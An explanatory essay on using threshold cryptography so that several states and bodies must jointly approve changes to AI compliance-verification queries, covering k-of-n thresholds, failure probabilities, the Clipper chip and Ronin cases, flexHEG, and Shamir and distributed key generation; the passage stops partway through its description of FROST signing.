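# Threshold cryptography and joint approval of changes to AI verification queries

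## What an AI verification query is and who can change it

An AI verification query is a computer program that answers a fixed question about how a company or state develops artificial intelligence. It runs on the developer's secret records and gives an outside party a short answer, such as yes or no. Researchers have proposed using such queries to check compliance with AI rules and treaties. For instance, a government could confirm that a rival has trained no model above an agreed size, without seeing the rival's code, training data or finished models.

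Developers have good reason to refuse ordinary inspection. The logs of an AI training data centre show how many chips the developer has, which experiments it is running and how quickly it is progressing, and an inspector who copies the logs can pass them on. A query limits what leaves the site to the one fact that the parties agreed to share. However, anyone who can replace the query's program can extract a different fact or copy out the whole log.

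One response is to give a group joint control over changes to the query. Threshold cryptography provides the techniques for this by dividing a secret key among several holders, who can use it only when enough of them act together. Rival states, firms and civil-society bodies could each hold a share of the key, and the machine would reject any new query that too few of them had approved. It is less clear how much power this shares, because parties who can block a query's final approval may still have little say in which queries get drafted and which are never considered.

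### From a secret log to a one-word answer

Suppose a developer has promised not to carry out any training run above 10^26 operations. A training run is the process of fitting a model to data. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and the total number is a common measure of a run's size. The developer's machines log when each run started and ended, how many chips it used, and how many operations it took.

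The verification query in this case is a program that reads the log, finds the largest run and compares it with 10^26. The threshold and the comparison are part of the code, so the person who wants the answer cannot adjust them. A disclosure rule accompanies the query and sets which part of the answer is released, to whom and how often. Here the rule might release a yes or no to every treaty member every three months, and withhold the size of the run and the name of the site.

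The parties need a way to identify the query's exact code. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash, and changing a single letter of the file produces a very different hash. For the functions in standard use, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If two governments each compute the hash of the query's code and get the same result, they can be confident that they have the same program.

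A hash identifies a program but doesn't show that anyone approved it, so the parties use digital signatures to record their consent. Each signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A party that signs the query's hash approves only that program, because altering the code changes the hash and the signature no longer matches.

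A developer could tamper with the program if it ran on the developer's ordinary machines, and an inspector could read the log if it ran on the inspector's. The program can instead run in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor meant to run code that the machine's owner can neither read nor alter. The log goes in encrypted, the query runs inside, and only what the disclosure rule allows comes out. However, researchers have broken into commercial enclaves more than once.

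Someone at a distance cannot see what an enclave is doing, so the hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement of which code it is running. The attestation normally includes the code's hash. The inspector checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the approved query. If both checks pass, the inspector accepts the answer as the output of that query. This shifts some of the inspector's trust from the developer to the manufacturer.

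### The right to change the question

A query has to be changeable. Programmers find bugs in it, and the parties may agree to look at something else. Training methods also improve, so training a model of a given ability takes fewer operations and can fall below an old threshold. Designers therefore allow for new queries, usually by having the machine accept any query whose hash carries a valid signature from the key that governs updates.

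The holder of that key can learn a great deal from small changes to the query. Suppose the answer is still only yes or no, but the holder can change the threshold at will and rerun the query immediately. If the developer's largest run is between 10^24 and 10^28 operations, the holder starts with a threshold of 10^26, and the answer eliminates half of the range (counted in powers of ten). A second threshold, in the middle of the remaining range, halves it again. After ten answers, the remaining range is 4/2^10, or about 0.004, of a power of ten, which gives the size of the run to within 1 per cent. Restricting answers to yes or no therefore offers little protection unless the threshold is fixed and there is a limit on how often anyone may run the query.

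The key is just as useful to a developer that wants to hide something. A developer holding the key could raise the threshold to 10^30 and train whatever it liked, and the query would still return an accurate "no". The inspector and the developer therefore each fear the other holding the key.

A k-of-n rule is an attempt to satisfy both. Each of n parties has one approval, and a change takes effect only when at least k of them approve. The machine can either count k separate signatures or require a threshold signature. A threshold signature is a single digital signature that at least k parties must produce together, each using its own share of the secret key.

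### Structured transparency and flow governance

The general form of the problem comes from research on privacy. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) examines what secret ballots, sealed envelopes and bomb-sniffing dogs have in common. It uses the term structured transparency for arrangements that enforce standards, fixed in advance, for who should be able to know what information, when, and how they may use it. Of these examples, a verification query is most like the dog, which signals whether a bag is safe and reveals nothing else about the contents.

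Three obstacles make this hard with paper and human inspectors. Once a person shares information, the recipient can copy it and use it freely. The relevant fact also usually comes bundled with others. A doorman who needs only a person's age, for example, also sees the name and address on their driver's licence. A trusted overseer brought in to solve both problems becomes well informed, and someone else must then oversee them, which Trask and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem. All three obstacles apply to training logs. An inspectorate with full access to every developer's records would be a valuable target for any intelligence service.

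The framework divides a solution into five components. Most of them have a clear counterpart in a verification query.

| Component | Meaning | Counterpart in a verification query |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Others can process information without seeing it | The enclave that takes in the log |
| Output privacy | The recipient cannot work back from the result to the data | The disclosure rule, with its limits on detail and frequency |
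| Input verification | The recipient can check where the information comes from | Evidence that the log is genuine |
| Output verification | The recipient can check the computation behind the result | Attestation of the query's code |
| Flow governance | Parties with a stake have guarantees that the use stays as intended | The rule on who must approve a change |

Flow governance is the component that concerns joint approval. Trask and colleagues observe that a system can satisfy the other four components and still leave open who has the authority to modify the flow. They point to escrow and executorship as legal devices for governing this, and to the multi-key safety-deposit box as a physical one. The box needs more than one key, so no keyholder can get at the documents alone.

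The comparison conveys the basic idea well, but it makes the cryptographic version look better than it is in one respect. People who open a deposit box together can see what they are doing, and they are finished once they lock it again. Keyholders who approve a new query never see the data, so they have to understand from the query's code what it will disclose. The program they authorise also keeps running after they approve it.

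The paper's digital equivalent is secure multi-party computation, a family of methods by which several parties compute a result together while each keeps its own input hidden. In principle, designers can choose any set of parties to govern the information this way, limited only by computing and network resources, and the mathematics prevents the forbidden use without relying on the threat of legal action. The paper doesn't give a protocol for amending a rule or say how many parties should have to agree. It does give some guidance on which parties to choose, suggesting in an example about household energy data that control be shared with consumer groups that are unlikely to collude against the customer.

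It also covers only how to enforce a flow once somebody has decided what the flow should be, not how to make that decision. Trask and colleagues warn that enforcing a flow precisely does not make it a good one. They write that one must always ask "ideal for whom", since the people with the power to design a system may want different things from the people subject to it. An approval group could enforce a query flawlessly even if only one of its members helped write it.

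Three years later, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) applied the framework to AI in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. A company could let outside researchers run specific computations on a model, such as a test for bias, without giving them the model. For especially sensitive models, flow governance could divide control among funding bodies, research partners and groups that protect vulnerable people, so that researchers get access only when several of these approve. Their closest practical example was a joint project of Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand. The project planned to use PySyft, an open software library, to let civil-society researchers audit the two companies' recommender systems, the programs that choose what users see.

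Approving access to a model differs somewhat from changing a standing rule. The parties approve access one use at a time, but they approve a rule change once, and every later answer follows from it.

Bluemke and colleagues added the edit problem to the original list of obstacles. Whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient may have no way of knowing. This limits any verification query, however many parties approved it. Attestation covers the code, but if the developer has left a training run out of the log, the approved query will run correctly on a false record.

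### Seven keyholders and two queries

A single example will serve for the rest of the discussion. It is fictional: no such group exists, and the two queries are made up for the purpose. Seven keyholders form the approval group:

- two rival states, A and B, both of which have large AI developers;
- a bloc of smaller states, C;
- an international agency, D;
- an industry body, E;
- two civil-society bodies, F and G.

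Five of the seven keyholders must approve a change, so k is 5 and n is 7. Any three who refuse can stop a change, since only four then remain. A set of keyholders large enough to do this is called a blocking group, and in a plain k-of-n scheme it needs at least n − k + 1 members.

The group has one query in force and one proposal before it.

| | Current query | Proposed query |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did any training run exceed 10^26 operations? | Which training runs exceeded 10^24 operations? |
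| Answer | Yes or no | A list of runs, each with its date and chip count |

The proposal lowers the threshold by a factor of 100 and has the query return a list instead of one word. The current disclosure rule would block the entire list, so the proposal needs a new rule as well as a new query.

Suppose one chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 25,000 chips about 116 days, and a developer might attempt only a few runs of that size. A run of 10^24 takes 1,000 chips about 29 days, and a large developer could do many of those as experiments. A rival could therefore get some idea from the list of how fast the developer's research is moving. The rival could also learn from the chip counts. The largest count is the minimum number of chips the developer has, and each count implies a minimum length for its run. For example, a run on 4,000 chips must have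 lasted at least a week to pass 10^24 operations at that speed.

There is still a reasonable case for the proposal, because a developer can divide a large project into several runs of 5 × 10^25 operations, each under the present threshold, and the current query will return "no" every time. The list would reveal those runs. It would not show whether they were part of the same project, but it would give the other parties grounds to ask.

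### Agreements in late 2026

As of late November 2026, joint cryptographic approval of verification queries is still at the stage of proposals and pilots. The flexHEG proposal for tamper-resistant processors attached to AI chips includes rule changes that need the consent of several parties, and pilot projects have run agreed tests on AI models inside enclaves, but no AI agreement in force between states is publicly known to use the method. The most prominent talks, between the United States and China, have much more modest published aims. The official wording quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commits the two governments to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but does not mention verification. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said he expects the two sides to exchange practices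 for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought a mechanism for notifying incidents was possible but did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance. By Bessent's account, Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that none of the written statements released after the talks included this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained publicly how anyone would monitor compliance with it.

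## Choosing the keyholders and how many must agree

The five-of-seven rule in the example is one possible choice. The parties have to decide how many keyholders to have (n), who they should be, and how many must approve a change (k). The arithmetic for n and k is simple, but its results can be badly misleading if one government or company can influence several keyholders.

### Two opposed risks

If k keyholders are corrupt, they can pass any change, because the machine checks only whether a change has enough approvals. Any n − k + 1 keyholders can block every change, whether they are hostile or merely absent.

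Raising k reduces the risk of capture but increases the risk of deadlock. The group can tolerate k − 1 corrupt keyholders and n − k missing ones, which add up to n − 1. The parties can choose k and n by deciding how many of each they want to tolerate. Tolerating b corrupt keyholders requires k to be at least b + 1, and tolerating m missing ones as well requires n to be at least b + m + 1. For example, tolerating four corrupt keyholders and two missing ones takes seven keyholders with k set to 5.

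A higher threshold can reduce safety by letting fewer members block an urgent action. The *Stages update* from L2BEAT, a group that analyzes blockchain security, describes a system in which ten of a council's 13 members can cancel a fraudulent record before it becomes final. An insider who wants the fraud to stand has to bribe only four members to do nothing for seven days. If all 13 had to agree, one bribe would be enough. An approval group would have the same problem if it discovered a query was leaking data, because the leak would continue until k keyholders approved a repair.

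To put numbers on the two risks, suppose each of the seven keyholders has a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable when a proposal comes up, independently of the others. The chance that at least m of them are unavailable is

P(at least m) = Σ C(7, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(7 − j), summed over j from m to 7,

where C(7, j) is the number of ways to choose j keyholders out of seven. At five of seven, deadlock requires three or more to be unavailable, and the sum comes to 0.0038, or about 0.4 per cent.

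The same formula gives the risk of capture if each keyholder also has a 5 per cent chance of being under an attacker's control. The attacker must control at least five of the seven keyholders. The term for exactly five is 21 × 0.05^5 × 0.95^2, or 5.9 in a million, and the terms for six and seven bring the total to 6.0 in a million.

| Approvals needed (k of 7) | Size of blocking group | Chance of deadlock | Chance of capture, per million |
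|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.02% | 194 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.4% | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 4.4% | 0.1 |
| 7 | 1 | 30% | 0.0008 |

With a unanimity rule, at least one keyholder would be unavailable about 30 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold from five to six makes capture nearly 60 times less likely and deadlock about 12 times more likely. The 5 per cent is an assumption, since no such group exists to measure, so the comparisons between rows are more useful than the individual figures.

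The deadlock column also understates the risk, because it counts only absences, and an attacker who controls a key can withhold approval. If each keyholder has a 5 per cent chance of being absent and an independent 5 per cent chance of being hostile, the chance that it will not approve is 9.75 per cent. The chance of deadlock when five of seven must agree then rises from 0.4 to 2.4 per cent.

Adding an eighth keyholder while keeping k at 5 lowers the chance of deadlock from absences to 0.04 per cent, but it also raises the chance of capture to 15 in a million, because the attacker has one more key to target.

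### When one government or supplier can reach several keys

All of these figures assume that the keyholders fail independently. But if the industry body E and the civil-society body F both had their headquarters in state A, a court order or private pressure there could reach three keys, including A's own. Similarly, if three keyholders bought the same model of signing device, its manufacturer could reach all three of their keys.

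If each keyholder's own risk stays at 5 per cent but A, E and F always fail together, there is a 5 per cent chance of losing all three, which is enough to block any change. Deadlock can also occur if three of the other four fail, but this adds very little. The total risk of deadlock is 5.0 per cent, about 13 times the earlier figure.

The effect on capture is larger. An attacker who gets the three linked keys needs only two of the remaining four, and the chance of getting those is 1.4 per cent. Multiplying this by the 5 per cent chance of getting the linked keys gives a capture risk of about 700 in a million, more than 100 times the earlier figure, even though each keyholder is as reliable as before.

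Even a weaker link between keyholders raises both risks. Suppose the seven keyholders fail independently as before, but there is also a 1 per cent chance of an event that hits A, E and F together. The chance of deadlock then rises to 1.4 per cent and the chance of capture to about 146 in a million.

A set of linked keys can block a change only if it has more than n − k members, and can pass one only if it has at least k. When five of seven keyholders must agree, one party can therefore safely reach two keys but not three. Lowering k to 4 would stop A from blocking changes alone, but A would then need only one more key to pass anything. Replacing F with a body based elsewhere would be better.

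Some shared suppliers are hard to avoid. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that the most advanced AI chips depend essentially on Nvidia for design and TSMC for fabrication. Keyholders can buy their signing devices from different companies, but the machines that count their approvals may all contain parts from the same supplier.

### The Clipper chip's two escrow agents

The US government announced the Clipper chip in 1993. It encrypted telephone calls but allowed the authorities to decrypt them with legal permission. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government planned to split a copy of the key between two holders, called escrow agents. The Department of Justice (1994) named the agents as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Department of Commerce, and the Automated Systems Division of the Treasury.

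This was a two-of-two scheme, so neither agent could decrypt a call alone. NIST's *Responses to Questions from the Senate Subcommittee on Technology and the Law* (1994) stated that one piece gave no information about the full key. A thief who broke into one agency, or a dishonest employee there, would have gained nothing.

However, both agencies belonged to the executive branch and answered to the President. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) warned that corruption at the top of government could spread to the agents. It cited earlier attempts by the President's office to use the tax service against political enemies. The Treasury also had a conflict of interest, because it had law-enforcement powers and could carry out some wiretaps itself.

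If each agent had an independent 5 per cent chance of misusing its piece, the chance that both would do so was 0.25 per cent. If a common superior had a 5 per cent chance of ordering the misuse, and both agents would obey, the chance of joint misuse was at least 5 per cent. The remaining protection against such a superior was procedural. According to the Department of Justice, an agency that wanted a key had to certify in writing that it had a lawful wiretap, and a lawyer on the investigation had to give the same assurance.

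The committee considered other kinds of agent and found problems with each. Courts already approved wiretaps, but they would also have to judge any misuse of the keys, including misuse by the courts themselves. Criminals might infiltrate a private key-holding company or set one up, and a company might cut corners to save money. The best argument for government agents was that voters can replace a government. By June 1994, as NIST told the Senate, a government working group was looking at possible agents outside the Cabinet departments.

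All of these candidates have conflicts of interest. Combining them in an approval group can still help if their conflicts differ, so that pressure that would corrupt a ministry would not also corrupt a court or a charity.

### The Ronin theft

In March 2022 thieves took about $622 million from Ronin, a blockchain network that serves the online game Axie Infinity, according to Fortune (2022). Nine computers, called validators, guarded the bridge through which money entered and left the network, and five of them had to sign each withdrawal. With an independent 5 per cent chance of getting each validator's key, the thieves would have obtained five or more about 33 times in a million.

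The keys were not independent. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators, one short of the threshold. Another belonged to the Axie DAO, a separate organisation. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that the DAO had given Sky Mavis permission to sign transactions on its behalf in November 2021, to help with a surge in users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

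The company's account, Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), traces the break-in to one Sky Mavis employee, whom the attackers had targeted through social channels. They used that employee's access to reach the company's four validators, then used the old permission to get a signature from the DAO's validator. Sky Mavis noticed the theft only six days later, when a user reported being unable to withdraw money. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers based in North Korea.

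Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators were slow to keep up with the network. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight. An attacker with five keys could no longer approve withdrawals, but any two validators could stop them. If each validator were independently unavailable 5 per cent of the time, withdrawals would stop about 7 per cent of the time.

The company also planned to have 21 validators within three months and eventually more than 100. The small number of validators, which the company blamed for the theft, only partly explains it. Nine keys would have given much better protection if one company's systems had not been able to produce five of the signatures, and a larger group could have the same weakness.

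An approval group could easily repeat the mistake. A keyholder with few staff might let a larger keyholder sign routine updates for it, and the official list of members would not change. The group therefore needs to check regularly both who is supposed to produce each signature and who can.

### Picking the members

Developers of rollups, which process transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and report the results to it, have a working rule for choosing such groups. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025), by Ethereum's co-founder, describes it. A security council may overrule a rollup's automatic checks only if at least 75 per cent of its members agree, with a minimum of six out of eight. Enough members to block a decision, which is three in a council of eight, must come from outside the main organisation. Base, the rollup associated with Coinbase, gives the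 same requirements for the group that approves its upgrades. If each member has an independent 5 per cent risk of failing to sign and the same risk of being compromised, a six-of-eight rule gives a 0.6 per cent chance of deadlock and a 0.4 in a million chance of capture.

The requirement for outsiders limits insiders to five of the eight members, so the main organisation cannot pass a change alone. Those five can still block any change, and they need only one outsider to pass one. Rival states would probably want a stricter test. They could count the keys that each government, supplier and funder can reach, and keep each count at n − k or below unless they mean to give that party a veto.

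Keyholders can also be fully independent and still want the same thing. States A and B are rivals, but both want to protect their developers' training records, and the industry body E represents such developers. When five of the seven keyholders must approve, these three form a blocking group, so the proposal for a list of training runs fails if they all oppose it, even if C, D, F and G approve.

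With a threshold of four, those other keyholders could impose the list on both states. Choosing between four and five therefore means deciding whether they should be able to overrule the states under inspection, and the failure probabilities can't settle that question. Writing about key escrow, the National Research Council committee similarly described k and n as policy judgements that balance the need for access against the fear of misuse, and asked whose needs those were.

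Seven seats are too few for every smaller state to have one. Gomes proposes regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur, which would check that AI hardware complies with agreed rules. The proposal does not give these authorities a vote on new queries, but one of them could hold the key of a bloc such as C. The bloc's members would then need their own procedure for deciding how to use the key.

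### Unanimous approvers or a supermajority

The most detailed discussion of these choices for AI concerns flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. In this design, a tamper-proof case contains an AI chip and a second processor that can verify claims about the chip's use or enforce rules on it. The power to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states", according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025).

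A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), compares two ways for states to share that power. Either a small set of named "approvers", mainly major states or blocs, must all sign every rule change, or each change needs a majority or supermajority of votes. The changes in that report are updates to the software on the second processor, but the comparison also applies to verification queries.

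Aarne and Petrie favour approvers as the simpler starting point. Because each approver can veto a change, the rules change only when the approvers agree about a risk, and no faction can use them for political ends. More approvers give more protection against abuse but take longer to agree. A new restriction has to satisfy the approver most tolerant of risk, and a larger group is likely to include someone more tolerant. With verification queries, the most secretive approver would decide how much the others could learn.

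A supermajority can act without its most reluctant member, which would worry a major state. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a coalition that slows a type of chip used mainly by one country, either because of a political dispute or to force that country to share its technology. Under a plain five-of-seven rule, B, C, D, F and G could approve a query that reads only A's records, and A could not stop them. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand a veto, whatever the system is called.

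They also say that a state needs n − k votes for a veto, but it needs n − k + 1. If a change needs five of seven votes to pass, n − k is two. When a state with two votes refuses, the other five can still pass the change, so the state needs a third vote to stop it. A treaty that copied the published figure would leave a state one vote short of the veto it thought it had.

However, the ability to overrule one state could prevent it from becoming too powerful, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might accept this if none of them knew which would be overruled. That condition seems hard to meet at present because the states with the largest AI developers can expect most queries to be about them. They therefore have more reason to insist on a veto than a state with no large developer.

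Aarne and Petrie discuss several ways to make a supermajority more acceptable:

- A state that disliked a new set of rules could fall back on a more restrictive basic set that still allowed ordinary computing. They doubt that a major state would accept this, because it could exclude the state from frontier AI research indefinitely.
- The system could limit the content of future rules, for example by banning any that disadvantage a particular state. It is difficult to express such a ban precisely enough for a machine to apply.
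- The system could allow rules to become only more permissive. This is easier to build, but it prevents the parties from tightening the rules when they discover a new danger.

For verification queries, the equivalent of the last option would be to allow only changes that reveal less. This would protect developers' secrets, but it would also rule out the proposed list of training runs, no matter how many keyholders supported it.

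The parties can use different thresholds for different decisions. Aarne and Petrie would require every approver to agree to a new set of rules, but perhaps only a majority to extend the current one. A majority could then keep the current rules in force after someone vetoes new ones. The rollup Scroll lets a small group pause the system and a minority of its security council restart it, according to L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update*.

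### Weighted votes and compound rules

One way to give a state a veto is to give it more votes. Aarne and Petrie allow for this, and think some multinational companies could have enough bargaining power to get a vote too. With weighted votes, n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to pass a change.

Suppose A and B have two votes each and the other five keyholders have one each, for a total of nine, and a change needs seven. If A refuses, seven votes remain and the change passes. Raising the requirement to eight lets A or B block a change alone, but it also lets any two of the others block one together. If A and B instead have three votes each, the total is 11. With nine votes needed, A or B can still block a change alone, but the others can block one only if three of them refuse.

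Giving a state extra votes does not make its approval more secure. The state could spread its votes among several representatives, but Aarne and Petrie expect it to have them all vote the same way. Someone who takes control of the state's signing office may also get all its votes at once. A party's share of the votes also doesn't show how much influence it has, which is why voting-power indices are discussed later.

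A compound rule is a direct statement of the requirement, such as "five of seven, including both A and B". Like the version with 11 votes, it requires A, B and any three of the others to approve a change. It is easier to read because an official can see that A has a veto without adding up votes.

The veto makes delays much more likely. With independent 5 per cent risks, A and B are both available 90.25 per cent of the time, and at least three of the other five are nearly always available, so deadlock rises from 0.4 per cent under the plain rule to 9.9 per cent. The chance of capture falls only by about half, from 6 to 3 in a million. The main benefit is political, because A and B know that no coalition can pass a change without them.

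Some compound rules have no weighted equivalent. Suppose a change needs approval from at least one of the two states, A and B, and at least one of the two civil-society bodies, F and G. A and F can pass it together, and so can B and G, so the votes of all four must add up to at least twice the number needed. But A and B cannot pass it by themselves, and neither can F and G, so the same votes must add up to less than twice the number needed. No weights can satisfy both conditions, so the machine has to check separately that each group has approved.

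More complicated rules also leave more room for mistakes. In August 2024 the Ronin network, which by then used weighted votes, installed an upgrade through its own governance process that caused its bridge to misread the number of votes needed for a withdrawal, according to The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024). The security firm Three Sigma found that the upgrade had left the minimum at zero, so any signature was enough. A limit on the size of withdrawals kept the amount taken to about $12 million of the more than $850 million in the bridge, and the people who exploited the error returned the money. The keyholders in an approval group would need to test the threshold in the machine's code as carefully as they had negotiated it.

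## Creating a shared key and signing with it

Once the parties have agreed on seven keyholders and a threshold of five, they need a form of approval that a machine can check. The simplest is a list of five separate signatures. The alternative is a single key that any five keyholders can use together but none holds in full. The keyholders must create the pieces of this key without anyone seeing the whole, and sign without putting the pieces together.

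### Splitting a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes how to split a secret, such as a key, into n pieces so that any k of them restore it and k − 1 reveal nothing about it. If the key were simply cut into seven strips, each strip would reveal part of it, and losing one would make the others useless.

The method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while many lines pass through a single point. Take a 2-of-3 scheme in which the secret is 6. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The person who splits the secret, called the dealer, picks a random slope, here 5, and gets the line

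f(x) = 6 + 5x.

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. The three keyholders receive the values at 1, 2 and 3 as their shares:

- f(1) = 11
- f(2) = 16
- f(3) = 21, which is 4 modulo 17

Suppose the first and third keyholders pool their shares. From x = 1 to x = 3, the line changes by 4 − 11 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17. The slope is therefore 10/2 = 5, and the secret, which is the line's value at x = 0, is 11 − 5 = 6.

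They can also get the secret from a weighted sum of their shares, 10 × 11 + 8 × 4 = 142, which is 6 modulo 17. Keyholder i's weight, λ_i, is the product of j/(j − i) over the other keyholders j who take part. For the first keyholder this is 3/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 17 means multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which is 1 modulo 17. The weight is therefore 3 × 9 = 27, which is 10 modulo 17. The weights depend only on who takes part. Threshold signing relies on this, because it lets each keyholder apply its own weight without seeing anyone else's share.

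One share alone gives no information about the secret. The first keyholder knows that f(1) = 11. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 11. If it were 1, the slope would be 10, and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the 17 possible secrets. The dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely, however much computing power the keyholder has.

For a five-of-seven scheme, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree four, which has four random coefficients in addition to the secret. *How to Share a Secret* explains that k points fix exactly one polynomial of degree k − 1. Four colluding keyholders would know no more about the secret than a stranger does. Real systems replace 17 with a much larger prime, often close to 2^252.

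### Creating a key that nobody has seen

The weak point of this scheme is the dealer, who knows the whole secret and could keep a copy. States A and B would be unlikely to trust each other in that role. Distributed key generation removes the need for a single dealer by having every keyholder act as a dealer. Each keyholder splits a random secret of its own among the group, and the group's key is the sum of these secrets, which nobody calculates.

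A dishonest keyholder could send out shares that don't lie on the same line, so the others need to check their shares without seeing the line. They can do this with an operation that is easy to perform and hard to reverse. In the small example, that operation is raising 8 to a power modulo 103. The powers of 8 repeat after 17 steps, so the exponents follow arithmetic modulo 17. Anyone can work out which power of 8 gives 9 by trying all 17. When there are about 2^252 possible exponents, nobody knows a practical way to find the right one on an ordinary computer. A keyholder who publishes g^a, where g is the agreed base, is therefore committed to the number a without revealing it.

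The election systems that use threshold keys follow a design by the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, which Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, in *REACTIVE*, set out in four steps. For a 2-of-n scheme the steps are:

1. Keyholder i picks a random line a_i + b_i x and publishes A_i = g^(a_i) and B_i = g^(b_i).
2. It privately sends each keyholder j the value of the line at x = j.
3. Keyholder j checks that g^(value received) = A_i × B_i^j.
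4. Keyholder j adds up the values from all the lines, including its own, to get its share of the group's key. The group's public key, Y, is the product of all the A_i.

A five-of-seven scheme works the same way, but each keyholder publishes five numbers and the check has five factors. In the small example, the first keyholder can reuse the line 6 + 5x.

| | Secret line | Value for keyholder 1 | Value for keyholder 2 | Value for keyholder 3 | Published A and B |
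|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholder 1 | 6 + 5x | 11 | 16 | 4 | 9 and 14 |
| Keyholder 2 | 3 + 2x | 5 | 7 | 9 | 100 and 64 |
| Keyholder 3 | 15 + 8x | 6 | 14 | 5 | 66 and 61 |
| Sum | 7 + 15x | 5 | 3 | 1 | Y = 72 |

The keyholders' final shares, in the bottom row, are 5, 3 and 1. The group's secret key is 7, which none of the three keyholders knows. 8^7 is 72 modulo 103, which matches the public key.

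Keyholder 3 can check the value 4 it received from keyholder 1. It calculates 8^4 = 79 and 9 × 14^3 = 79, so the value is correct. If keyholder 1 had sent 5 instead, keyholder 3 would have calculated 8^5 = 14, which doesn't match 79, and complained. The usual procedure then requires keyholder 1 to publish the disputed value, so everyone can run the same check and see who is at fault.

### How a minority could take the whole key

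These checks don't stop every attack. Benaloh and colleagues found that a protocol published in 2013 for use in elections was insecure, despite a claimed proof that it worked for any threshold. It was Pedersen's protocol, which he had designed for groups with an honest majority, meaning that n is at least 2k − 1.

The attack is easiest to follow in a three-of-three scheme, where each keyholder has a curve with three coefficients and publishes A, B and C. Suppose keyholder 1 is honest and the other two are not. Keyholder 3 waits until the others have published, and then does the following:

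1. It picks a secret t and decides that the group's public key will be Y = g^t.
2. It publishes A_3 = Y/(A_1 × A_2), so that the product of the three A values is Y.
3. It sends keyholder 1 a random number u as its share, publishes a random B_3, and sets C_3 = g^u/(A_3 × B_3).

Keyholder 1 checks that g^u = A_3 × B_3 × C_3. The check passes because keyholder 3 chose C_3 to satisfy it. Keyholder 3 doesn't know the curve it has supposedly shared, but it knows t, the group's entire secret key.

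The attack works whenever there are fewer than k honest keyholders, because they are then too few to determine a colluder's curve by themselves. In the seven-member group with k = 5, three colluders are enough, since only four honest keyholders remain. Three is also the smallest number of keyholders that can block a change, so under the flawed protocol a group just large enough to block a change could also have given itself the power to approve any change without the others.

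One simple remedy is for all the keyholders to commit to their published values before anyone reveals them, which prevents keyholder 3 from choosing last. Another is for each keyholder to prove that it knows the secret numbers behind its values, as the ElectionGuard voting software requires. Belenios, a voting system that cited the flawed protocol, was safe because its developers had added a different proof, that each keyholder knows its final share. Benaloh and colleagues proved that this version protects encrypted votes against up to k − 1 corrupt keyholders, for any k up to n. Their proof covers encryption, so a group that wants a signing key needs a separate proof.

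### Who really controls the shares

The mathematics assumes that each keyholder controls its own share. Benaloh and colleagues studied how keys were handled in real elections and found that this was hardly ever true.

In Franklin County, Idaho, ordinary citizens acted as keyholders in the 2022 general election. Their devices came with the software already installed and opened only with a keyholder's fingerprint. Afterwards the devices went into safes controlled by the election administrator, along with thumb drives that held copies of the keys in case a device failed. This gave one official custody of everything needed to defeat the county's threshold scheme.

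The Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium was more careful. Its keyholders used laptops without hard disks or network connections, and a program short enough for outside experts to review during the ceremony. Its scheme needed every key, so the ceremony also produced backup copies on USB sticks, but the keyholders kept control of their secret keys throughout. Swiss Post runs its four keys on four machines with different operating systems, to limit the damage from a flaw in any one of them. The teams in charge all seem to answer to Swiss Post, although the cantons also generate their own keys.

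Organisers can be tempted to get copies of all the keys, because the public will probably blame them and the software supplier if a volunteer loses a key and the count fails.

The two states in the approval group could afford to write their own software, but the civil-society bodies F and G might not. If F and G accepted a program from state A or the industry body E, the program's author could copy their shares. This would recreate the weakness behind the Ronin theft. Each keyholder should therefore get its device and software from a source it chooses, and the group may have to pay for this.

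### Signing in two rounds

FROST is a widely studied method of producing a threshold signature. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify it in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, an Internet Research Task Force document that is informational and not an official internet standard.

FROST produces a Schnorr signature, which is easier to understand with a single signer first. The signer has a secret key s and a public key Y = g^s. To sign a message, it takes these steps:

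1. It picks a random number r, used once and called a nonce, and calculates R = g^r.
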